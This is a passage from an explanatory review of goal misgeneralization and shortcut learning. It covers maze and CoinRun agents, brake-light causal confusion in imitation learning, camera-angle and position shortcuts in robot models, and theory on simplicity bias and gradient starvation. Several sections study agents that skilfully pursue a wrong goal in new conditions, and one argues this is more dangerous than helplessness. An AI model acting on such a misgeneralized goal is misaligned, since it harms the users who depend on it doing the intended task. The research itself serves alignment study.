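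Rare exceptions can fail to correct an agent that has learned the wrong goal. Let α be the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from the wrong one, and let the total reward in a level range from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average. Training never finds a perfect agent, only one whose average reward is within some margin ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, an agent with the wrong goal can also fall within that margin. This shows only that training can produce such an agent. Which goal the agent learns still depends on the biases of the network and the training method.

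Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore replace the average with regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets there:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level, *V* is the expected reward, and π′ ranges over all possible policies. The aim is to find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, an objective known as minimax regret. In practice, a second program looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on those.

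Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, and a mouse that heads for the corner gets no reward in those levels. It loses only 0.01 reward on average, but its regret in those levels is 1. A program that searches for high-regret levels would train the mouse almost entirely on them until it learned to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of levels from the same game, if it can see everything about the level.

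The proof has demanding conditions. Designers must be able to produce levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, even if they don't know in advance what the wrong one is, and the reward must be correct in those levels. Training must also come close to the optimum, which the available methods did not always do. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels distinguished the two goals, while ordinary training needed 10%. The best method worked in all three games at every share above zero that the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000, but it relied on a program that could solve each level and calculate the best possible reward exactly.

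Without such a solver, a method has to estimate the best possible reward, for example from the best result the agent has had in that level. This worked poorly in keys and chests, where one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training. An agent that collects too many keys rarely does well in a level with few chests, so its best result there is poor, its estimated regret is small, and the program is unlikely to choose that level.

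### Wrong goal or wrong cue

Everything in these experiments could also be described as a network relying on the wrong cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues regard goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning, except that the shortcut is a reward function instead of a policy. Saying that the network has a wrong goal is helpful if it lets us predict behavior that we couldn't predict from its reliance on a wrong cue.

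Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail in unfamiliar conditions. It may stop doing anything sensible, or it may skilfully pursue the wrong goal. They argue that the second is potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can cause much worse outcomes than a helpless one.

Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, alongside a partner that did so correctly. When they swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe the penalties it received. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they instead turned the agent's visual input upside down, it got stuck. Both failures came from an unfamiliar input, but the agent's skill at navigating made only the first one worse.

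Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to distinguish such cases. It estimates the probability that an agent's path through a grid came from something heading for a particular square, rather than from a device that reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. The probability was 0.9999 for a path to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The researchers wrote these paths themselves to represent each kind of failure, so the test shows that the formula can work but not that it would classify a trained network correctly. They also say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

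Shah and colleagues use a looser definition. A system has the wrong goal if it could do the intended task in the new conditions but its behaviour fits a different goal, whether or not it represents any goal internally. They apply this to classifiers too, so the wolf and husky classifier has the goal of detecting snow, and the pneumonia network has the goal of detecting the hospital. The word "goal" adds very little here, because saying that a classifier aims to detect snow leads to the same predictions about its answers as saying that it uses snow.

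Attributing a goal to an agent can predict more than identifying a cue its network uses. If a mouse's goal is to reach the corner of a maze, it should find another way there when its usual route is blocked, which "the network uses location" does not imply. Brown and Young also found that their agents' choices were fairly consistent. They used some of each agent's choices to give every object a single score for that agent. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training did not require this consistency, since the agents had never had to choose between two rewarding objects. It is reasonable to call such scores preferences, although they still depended on cues such as shape and colour.

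An agent's goal is hard to name because several goals usually fit the same behaviour. "Reach the end wall" and "keep moving right" described the CoinRun agent equally well until the researchers made a wall it could pass through. For the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, neither "reach the cheese" nor "reach the corner" is right. A more accurate description has to include how far away the cheese is, both in steps and in a straight line, which makes it a description of cues rather than a goal.

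## Timers, indicator lights and other extra observations that mislead agents

Adding an observation to an agent's input can make the agent perform worse, even if the observation is accurate. An ideal learner could ignore anything that didn't help, but training favours whatever most easily predicts the reward or the right action in the training data. A timer or an indicator light can do that better than the features the designer had in mind.

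The misleading cue was part of the level in CoinRun and the maze games, but in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* it was part of the display, where a scoreboard in the top left corner shows the time. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for moving forward through 47 side-scrolling levels and trained them until they reached a reward of 5,000. Maps of the pixels that most affected the agents' actions highlighted the scoreboard. The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached 5,000.

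The game is deterministic, so the same actions at the same moments always have the same result. The timer therefore shows roughly how far the agent has got, and the agent can learn when to jump without seeing what it is jumping over.

Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the agents' average reward on 11 new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains are probably real, but they close little of the gap to the 5,000 reached in training. Other misleading cues remained on the screen, as the maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which move backwards as Sonic moves forward. Since new levels were enough to expose the problem, it is closer to overfitting than to a shortcut.

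### The brake light

An agent can learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. In behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, an expert performs the task and a network learns to predict the expert's action from the observation at that moment.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical networks that learn to drive from the same demonstrations. One receives a picture of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

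Suppose the driver brakes for a pedestrian in 20 consecutive frames out of every 200, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and in the first frame afterwards, when it is still on. It is right in the other 198 frames, or 99% of the time. But a car that follows this rule never starts braking, because its light turns on only after it has braked.

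The light predicts braking because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. The driver's last action turned on the light, and the pedestrian who caused that action is usually still there. A variable that influences two others in this way is called a confounder. In de Haan and colleagues' notation, the confounder at time *t* is the previous observation and action together:

*Z*ᵗ = [*X*ᵗ⁻¹, *A*ᵗ⁻¹]

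An experiment would show that the light doesn't cause the braking. In the example, the driver brakes in 19 of the 20 frames with the light on, so *p*(brake | light on) is 95%. If someone switched the light on at random moments, the driver would still brake only for pedestrians, in 10% of frames. This probability is written *p*(brake | do(light on)), where "do" means that someone set the variable from outside.

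### Why held-out demonstrations miss the fault

Developers normally test a cloned network on demonstrations held out of training. The expert is driving in those too, so the brake light is still on at nearly all the right moments, and the brake-light rule scores 99% again. Once the network drives, its own actions control the light, and this change of driver makes the cue unreliable even if the road and weather are exactly the same as in training.

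De Haan and colleagues tested this on five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which a car has to get up a hill; Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, one with the expert's previous action added to the observation and one without it. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small white number in the corner of the screen.

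All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Networks that did not see the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action predicted held-out actions better than the other network but played worse, so a developer who chose between them by validation score would have picked the worse player.

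Wang and colleagues, whom de Haan and colleagues cite, found a similar result for driving in a realistic video game. They trained two networks of the same design to drive from overhead pictures, and gave one of them the car's recent path as well. Perplexity measures how well a network predicts the expert's actions, and lower perplexity means better predictions.

| Input | Validation perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
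|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Adding the history improved the predictions but cut the distance driven by nearly half. The figures for interventions and collisions vary too much to be conclusive on their own. A car's recent path also contains more information than its past actions, so this comparison cannot show which part of the history made the driving worse. The Atari and control tests give clearer evidence of the cause, because the researchers added only the previous action.

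*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known forms of the problem. In the inertia problem, a driving network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a network that receives past observations learns to repeat its previous action.

### Searching for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to work out which inputs caused the expert's actions and let the network use only those. If an observation has *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ possible subsets. Instead of training a network for each, they train a single network that receives a different random subset each time:

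π_G(*X*) = *f*([*X* ⊙ *G*, *G*])

Here *G* is a row of *n* ones and zeros. Multiplying the observation *X* by *G* sets every excluded variable to zero. The network *f* also receives *G*, so it can distinguish an excluded variable from one that happens to be zero. After training, setting the brake light's entry in *G* to zero gives a policy that cannot use the light.

The demonstrations are not enough to identify the right subset, because subsets that include the light also predict the expert's actions very well. The researchers therefore either let the network act with various subsets and record the total reward for each run, or look for situations where the subsets lead to the most different actions and ask the expert what to do there. With 30 variables there are more than a billion subsets, so they use a simple linear model to estimate how much each variable helps and concentrate the search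 on the promising subsets.

In MountainCar and Hopper, the reward-based search found the correct variables within tens of runs. For the Atari games, the researchers first had to compress each picture into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance somewhat. The search then recovered all the performance lost to the added number in Pong and UpNDown, and some of it in Enduro. Asking the expert did not work for the Atari games.

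The remedy needs either a reward or an expert who can answer questions, while behavioural cloning is appealing because it needs neither. The remedy also requires causes and misleading cues to be in separate variables. When the researchers used a random rotation to mix MountainCar's variables, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. They tested the remedy only on tasks to which they had added the misleading cue themselves.

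### Confounding or feedback

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that such networks fail but reject the causal explanation. They argue that the network in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe everything that influenced the expert, so there was no true confounder. In the braking example, once a network knows whether a pedestrian is in the road, the light adds no information about what the driver will do. Behavioural cloning would learn this from unlimited demonstrations covering every combination of light and pedestrian. Real demonstrations are limited, and only two frames in every 200 show the light on without a pedestrian or off with one.

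On this account, feedback causes the harm. A network that brakes by mistake then receives an input showing that it has just braked, which makes it brake again. It soon reaches situations that the expert rarely or never demonstrated, where it makes more mistakes. If the network errs with probability ε at each of *T* steps, the number of extra mistakes can grow as fast as *T*²ε, instead of *T*ε. In a run of 100 steps with an error rate of 0.1%, that means up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

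The two explanations lead to different remedies. De Haan and colleagues look for inputs to exclude, while Spencer and colleagues keep the inputs, run the network in a simulator to see which situations it gets into, and adjust the training to suit those situations. This works if the expert visited all of them at least occasionally. Spencer and colleagues concede to de Haan and colleagues that cloning would fail even with unlimited data if something the network cannot observe influenced the expert.

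Guo and colleagues count the objection as a denial of a real problem, and offer a case in which they say more data would not help. They start with a large robot model and leave it unchanged. A small network learns to correct its movements from a human operator who sometimes takes over. The correction it has to learn is

Δ = *a*ₕ − *a*_b

where *a*ₕ is the operator's action and *a*_b is the action the large model had intended. It seems natural to show the small network *a*_b, since that is what it has to correct. But the small network can then copy *a*_b with its sign reversed, which cancels the large model's contribution and leaves the small network to learn the operator's whole action from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that the two learning problems are equivalent.

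In a simulated test in which a robot placed a soft pad on a target, the large model succeeded 57.5% of the time alone and 95.0% of the time with the small network's corrections. When the small network also received the intended action, success fell to 40.0%, below the large model's rate alone.

This is a clear case of an extra observation doing harm, but it only partly answers Spencer and colleagues. The proof shows that the small network must learn the operator's whole action however much data it has. It does not show that the network would fail to do so with unlimited data. Guo and colleagues themselves blame the failure on a small network with few corrections to learn from, and Spencer and colleagues also attribute such failures to limited data and network size. In practice, both groups expect a network to rely on a highly predictive input that becomes misleading once the network is in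 control.

### The camera angle instead of the instruction

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction as input and output movements. The instruction is supposed to determine the task. If the images also reveal which task comes next, a model can do well in training without relying much on the instruction.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked three models in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in the models' training data, Open X-Embodiment, but in different parts of it. Open X-Embodiment combines more than a million robot demonstrations from many smaller data sets, each with its own rooms, camera positions and tasks, so the look of a scene strongly predicts the task.

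Xing and colleagues measure this link on a scale from 0 to 1. For two data sets of equal size that share no viewpoints or tasks, it is

4 ÷ (*C* + 4)

where *C* is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two sets, measured in bits. If each set has one viewpoint and one task, *C* is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task completely. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, *C* is 8 and the link falls to 1/3.

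Researchers trained a model called π0 to control a real robot arm, showing it one object from one camera position and another object from a second position. They then gave it the instruction for one object while it saw the scene from the camera position paired with the other. The model succeeded in 20% of trials and scored 0.6 on a scale of how often it did the task that matched the camera position. After the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, success rose to 75% and the score fell to 0. Generating artificial views of each scene from the other camera position also helped, and the model then succeeded in 55% of trials and scored 0.15.

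More variety does not always help. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave every task its own viewpoint. One model's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero, because each added viewpoint was another reliable sign of the task.

### Reaching for where the object used to be

LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Its tests repeat the training tasks with the objects moved by a barely visible amount. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the scenes more, and models that had succeeded more than 90% of the time often failed completely. When objects were in new places, two of the three models tested, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded. The third, π0.5, succeeded 38% of the time in its best group of tasks.

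Some failures suggest what the models had learned. In one test, the researchers removed the bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, and the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless letters, the arm made nearly the same movements. These are individual examples, not success rates, but they match the results for moved objects.

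In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) measured how far an object has to move before π0.5 fails. They also tested their own company's model, which they had trained on demonstrations with rearranged scenes. The table gives success rates when the object moves along one axis of the tabletop.

| Distance moved | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 98% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88% |
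| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% |

At 35 cm, the object was out of the arm's reach in half the tasks, so no model could have completed them. π0.5 also failed the other half. Its steady decline suggests that it can adjust its movements somewhat but depends heavily on the original position.

Singh and Kanjilal also found a reason to distrust LIBERO-PRO's results on changed tasks. The benchmark's usual software takes the instruction from a file name that stays the same when the task changes, so it may give a model the old instruction but score it on the new task. One re-evaluation, posted in an online discussion, reported a 26% success rate for π0.5 on changed tasks when it received the correct instruction, compared with the official 1%. The problem does not affect the results for moved objects, because the task stays the same.

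Newer models still have this problem. In *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one element of a LIBERO task at a time, such as the object to pick up, the place to put it or the surrounding scene. Most changes recombined things from the training data, though one group of tests used unfamiliar objects.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 86.0% | 8.5% |
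| π0.5 | 94.0% | 39.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 14.0% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 20.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6% | 13.0% |

The models often went to the wrong object but could still handle the right one. Success on the changed tasks rose by up to 56.8 percentage points when Zhang and colleagues used a separate program to bring the gripper close to the correct object before the model took over. Similarly, the CoinRun agent jumped hazards skilfully but pursued the wrong goal and went past the coin.

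### A memory that works as a clock

Some tasks require a robot to remember what it has done. If it must lift a cube three times before pressing a button, the current picture does not show how many lifts are left, because the scene looks almost the same each time. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) tested a model that stores 32 time-stamped pictures, spaced evenly over the time since it started. They made the robot pause twice for five seconds while nothing in the scene changed. The table shows how many of 50 attempts succeeded in two simulated counting tasks, one with repeated picks and the other with repeated swings between two targets.

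| Condition | Picking | Swinging |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 47 | 44 |
| Two pauses | 16 | 10 |
| The same pauses, left out of the memory | 45 | 47 |

In nearly all the failures, the robot pressed the button too early, as if the pauses had been extra repetitions. When the picking task required two or more repetitions, the robot never succeeded if it had paused. The robot paused in exactly the same way in the last row, so the failures came from the pictures and time stamps that the pauses left in its memory.

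A model would learn this because the demonstrations proceed at a steady pace. The time alone gives the correct number of completed repetitions at 89% of moments in the picking task and 80% in the swinging task. Zhang and An changed the time stamps without pausing the robot and confirmed that the model used them. When they multiplied the stamps by 1.5, successes in the picking task fell from 47 to 18, and the robot pressed too early in every failure. When they halved the stamps, the robot made extra repetitions.

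When the robot paused, a model trained without the time stamps still succeeded in only 21 of 50 attempts on one task and 14 of 50 on the other. The pictures were evenly spaced in time, so a pause filled some of the 32 input slots with pictures in which nothing happened, and the model treated these as progress. Deleting the clock from the observations can therefore still leave the model with a rough measure of elapsed time.

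Adding pauses to the training demonstrations also failed, and made the model worse at counting when there were no pauses. A better approach was to shorten the memory by collapsing any stretch in which the robot and its surroundings returned to an earlier state. This recovered at least half of the lost successes without retraining. However, the program that detected these stretches used exact information from the simulator, which a real robot would not have. It could also mistake a real repetition for a stretch in which nothing had happened, because putting a cube down and returning to it restores an earlier state.

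### What an agent loses with an observation

Removing an observation is the simplest way to stop an agent from relying on it, but misleading observations often contain useful information. Covering a dashboard to hide the brake light also hides the speed. Spencer and colleagues point out that a controller often needs its own past actions to move smoothly. Guo and colleagues removed the large model's intended action from the small network's input but kept the size of the intended movement, which helps the small network judge how large a correction to make.

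In Zhang and An's experiments, π0.5 without memory completed the picking task in 18 of 50 attempts, compared with 47 for the version with memory. With two 15-second pauses, the version without memory completed 19 and the version with memory completed 16. So memory helps a lot when the robot never pauses, but may not help when it often has to wait. Some other tasks depend on how long something takes, and a robot that discards pauses would get those wrong.

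An extra observation can also make a robot more reliable if its training data vary enough. Singh and Kanjilal's model receives camera images and a list of the objects in the scene with their positions. When they shuffled the positions in the list without changing the images, the success rate fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, which shows that the model used the list. Removing the list made no difference in the original layouts but lowered the success rate from 96.5% to 69% in layouts where objects had swapped places. The researchers did not test the list and the varied training demonstrations separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

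In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) keep the whole picture and instead make it harder for a model to infer the task from it. During training, a small classifier learns to identify the task from the model's visual features. The part of the model that produces those features receives the classifier's training signal with its sign reversed, so it learns to produce features that make the classifier fail. The visual cues to the task therefore keep changing during training, while the written instruction remains a reliable cue.

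Gerigk and colleagues used two simulated tasks, each with its own camera angle in training, and then swapped the angles. The table shows average results before and after they applied the method they call task scrubbing.

| Model | Success with exchanged angles | Did the task that matched the angle | Success with original angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
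| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Before the change, SmolVLA and π0 learned from the same demonstrations, but only π0 followed the camera angle. The data therefore do not fully determine which cue a model uses. SmolVLA still failed 90% of the time when the camera angles were exchanged, so avoiding this shortcut was not enough to do the task.

The method does not work reliably for every model. For π0.5, it worked in two of three training runs, but in the third the model still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time. In another simulated task, where the background colour indicated what to do, scrubbing raised π0.5's success on new combinations from 0% to 39% but lowered its success on familiar ones from 97% to 57%.

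The results on a real robot were better. The robot had to place a cup on the left or the right, and in training both the cup's colour and a towel in the background indicated the side. One version of SmolVLA improved from 0% to 100% success on tests with these cues reversed, and its success on familiar combinations hardly changed. Each result comes from a single training run.

After scrubbing, the models relied much less on the cue when choosing actions, but they still contained it. Simple classifiers trained afterwards could identify the task from the visual features.

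To use the method, a developer needs a task label for every demonstration and has to decide how strongly to apply the method to each model. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength partly by checking success on the exchanged combinations, but a developer who did not suspect the camera angle would have no such combinations to check. The researchers have not yet found a reliable way to set the strength from ordinary test results alone.

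## Why training settles on one cue, and what changes the choice

Training adjusts the numbers inside a network, called weights, only to reduce the network's loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. When two cues agree on every training example, the loss is the same whichever one the network uses, so something other than the loss must determine which cue it uses.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine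 this rate but not β and *D* separately. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2. With the first pair, about 30% of the population is ill at the peak, and with the second, less than 5%.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same ambiguity in neural networks by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between runs. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A run's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

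The random seed also affects how much a model relies on a particular shortcut. The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, and all were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. On test sentences about people's jobs, the correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

Other shortcuts arise because the training data favour the wrong cue, so retraining with another seed will not fix them. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous, and their judgement may rest on information that the photograph lacks. In that case, a model must use the ink to get the best possible score on held-out photographs. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure.

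### Two cues and one answer

A very small network shows how training can choose between cues that agree. Let the right answer *y* be +1 or −1. The intended cue equals *y*, and the spurious cue equals 3*y*. The network multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results:

output = *w*₁ · *y* + *w*₂ · 3*y* = (*w*₁ + 3*w*₂) · *y*

Any pair of weights with *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ = 1 gives exactly the right output on all the training data. The pairs differ once the spurious cue is reversed:

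| Weight on intended cue | Weight on spurious cue | Output in training | Output with spurious cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | *y* | *y* |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | *y* | −0.8*y* |
| 0 | 1/3 | *y* | −*y* |

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. With squared error, the size of each move is proportional to the remaining error times the value of the cue. The spurious cue is three times as large, so its weight changes three times as fast. If both weights start at zero, *w*₂ is always 3*w*₁, and training stops when *w*₁ + 9*w*₁ = 1, which gives the middle row of the table. The spurious cue then supplies 0.9 of the output and the intended cue 0.1, so reversing the spurious cue makes every answer wrong.

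The larger cue contributes more to the output because its weight grows faster and is then multiplied by a larger value. If the spurious cue were *k* times as large as the intended one, its share of the output would be *k*²/(1 + *k*²). Measuring the spurious cue in different units could therefore change which cue dominates, without changing how much information either one carries.

The result also depends on the starting weights. If training had begun with *w*₁ = 0.5 and *w*₂ = 0, it would have ended at 0.55 and 0.15, and the output with the spurious cue reversed would be 0.1*y*, which has the correct sign but is close to zero. D'Amour and colleagues note that, for models of this kind, gradient descent starting from zero picks the solution with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. In this example, the solution reached from zero has a sum of 0.1, compared with 1 for the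 rule that uses only the intended cue.

### Levels that show the same thing twice

Song and colleagues, who masked the scoreboard in *Sonic*, describe the corresponding problem for an agent that trains on a set of game levels. They write its observation as

φ_θ(*s*) = *h*(*f*(*s*), *g*_θ(*s*))

Here *s* is the underlying state, such as the positions of objects, and θ identifies the level. The function *f* produces the parts that look the same in every level, such as the monsters, and *g*_θ produces the parts specific to level θ, such as its background texture. The function *h* combines these parts into one picture.

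Their simplest test is a control problem in which the best action is a fixed linear function of the state, *a* = *Ps*. The agent sees the state twice, once through a matrix *W* that is the same in every level and once through a matrix *W*_θ that is random for each level. It could recover the state from either copy. In any single level, the following policy is therefore optimal for every value of α:

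*a* = α · *P*(state from the common copy) + (1 − α) · *P*(state from the level's own copy)

Only α = 1 works in every level. With any other value, part of the action depends on a matrix that the next level will replace.

Song and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version of the problem, gradient descent from random starting weights cannot remove the level-specific part, so the agent does worse on new levels than on its training level. In their experiments, the common copy had 100 numbers and the level-specific copy had 1,000 by default. The loss on new levels grew roughly with the square root of the level-specific copy's size. Like the factor of 3 in the two-cue example, the extra numbers make that copy easier to learn from without making it more informative.

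### Strong cues

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how often the cue points to the right answer in training. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. They built artificial data sets in which they could vary the two independently, and compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, since some reliance on a second cue can be correct.

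In these data the intended cue was right 90% of the time. When the researchers made the other cue strong enough in the input, networks preferred it even though it was right less often. Deeper networks were more biased towards it. The researchers found the same effect with pictures of a coloured square and a coloured circle, where each shape's colour was a cue to the answer. When the circle took up more of the picture, ResNet-18 favoured its colour over the square's, which was more predictive.

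Networks may also rely on backgrounds partly because backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds pictures and found that the networks used the background more than its predictivity justified. Making the bird larger, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat.

Their theorem makes the trade-off exact under strong assumptions. It covers a two-layer network so wide that a fixed mathematical function, called a kernel, describes its learning. The two classes must form tight Gaussian clusters, and the proof replaces the kernel of a ReLU network with a quadratic approximation. ReLU, the most common non-linear step in neural networks, sets negative numbers to zero. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the cue's strength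 in the input and μ is the distance by which it separates the classes. For example, the network becomes more sensitive to a cue that is right 85% of the time than to one that is right 90% of the time once the less accurate cue is about 1.24 times as strong. The difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little idea of its size.

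Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks are unbiased, which is consistent with the two-cue example because of how they define bias. They measure how much rescaling a cue changes the learned function, ignoring its overall size. A linear network in their setting learns only one function, so rescaling changes only its size, and the measure is zero for both cues. That function still weights each cue by its strength, and for cues of *y* and 3*y* it gives the same split of 10% and 90%.

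### Simple cues

A cue can be strong but hard to use. For example, the right answer might alternate as the cue's value rises, with "yes" for the lowest band of values, "no" for the next, "yes" for the one after, and so on. Using this cue takes several thresholds, whereas an ordinary cue needs only one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020; not the team that studied goal misgeneralization) measures a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces that the best decision boundary needs.

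Researchers trained networks on data with one simple cue, which separated the classes at a single threshold, and many banded cues, in which the classes alternated across bands of values. Any one of these cues was enough to classify every example, but the networks used only the simple one. Scrambling all the banded cues had no effect, while scrambling the simple cue reduced the networks to guessing. This held even when there were 249 banded cues.

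The researchers saw the same thing in pictures that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph of a vehicle, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks classified the pictures by the digit alone, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only cue.

Training can also settle on a simple cue when more complex cues are more predictive. In another data set, the simple cue was right 95% of the time and the banded cues were always right. Small networks trained on the banded cues alone reached 100% on new data, but with the simple cue added, they ignored the banded cues and scored about 95%. The shortcut lowered even the ordinary test score, so the usual explanation, that an ordinary test cannot tell the two rules apart, does not apply here.

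The accompanying theorem is narrower than the experiments. It assumes one single-threshold cue, one three-band cue and some irrelevant inputs. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and training starts from small random weights, adjusts only the first layer and uses many examples. Under these assumptions, the weight on the single-threshold cue grows, while the weight on the three-band cue stays close to its starting value. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such work had lacked a general definition of a feature, and they supply one for networks with a single hidden layer.

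### When one cue stops another from being learned

A network can fail to learn a useful second cue because the first cue reduces how much it learns from each example. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, under which an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. At 50%, this factor is 0.5. Once the network can use the background to classify the example with 99% confidence, the factor is 0.01, and the network learns hardly anything about the bird from it.

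Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give this effect a formal definition. The name comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for frequent features that slow the learning of rare ones. Let *s*₁ be the strength of the stronger cue and *z*₂ the trained network's response to the weaker one. The stronger cue starves the weaker if

d*z*₂ / d(*s*₁²) < 0

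so that making the first cue stronger reduces what the network learns about the second. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens in a very wide network that behaves as a linear function of its weights, with two classes, a penalty on large weights, and two cues of unequal strength that overlap slightly in the training examples.

They illustrate the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book can learn the arrows and make no errors. In their view, this is harmful only because nothing then pushes the network to learn chess, even though the book contains the information it would need.

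LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the whole process in a nonlinear network. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The right answer is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as XOR. Neither of these numbers predicts the answer alone. The third number is the spurious cue, which equals the answer in all but a fraction λ of examples.

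Both rules grow exponentially at first, and at similar rates, but the spurious cue has a head start that increases with the square root of *d*. By the time the network starts to learn XOR, it already classifies most examples confidently by the third number, and the starvation effect sets in. The theorem shows that, as *d* grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples that follow the spurious cue and to 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with enough examples to learn XOR if the spurious cue were absent.

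The network in this proof has two layers, and ordinary small-batch training adjusts both of them, which is closer to practice than the earlier theorems. But the proof also requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as *d* grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a calculation for one idealised unit. In the calculation, the spurious cue stops growing when the network's confidence in it equals the share of examples in which it is right. XOR then grows at the rate

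*R* = 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

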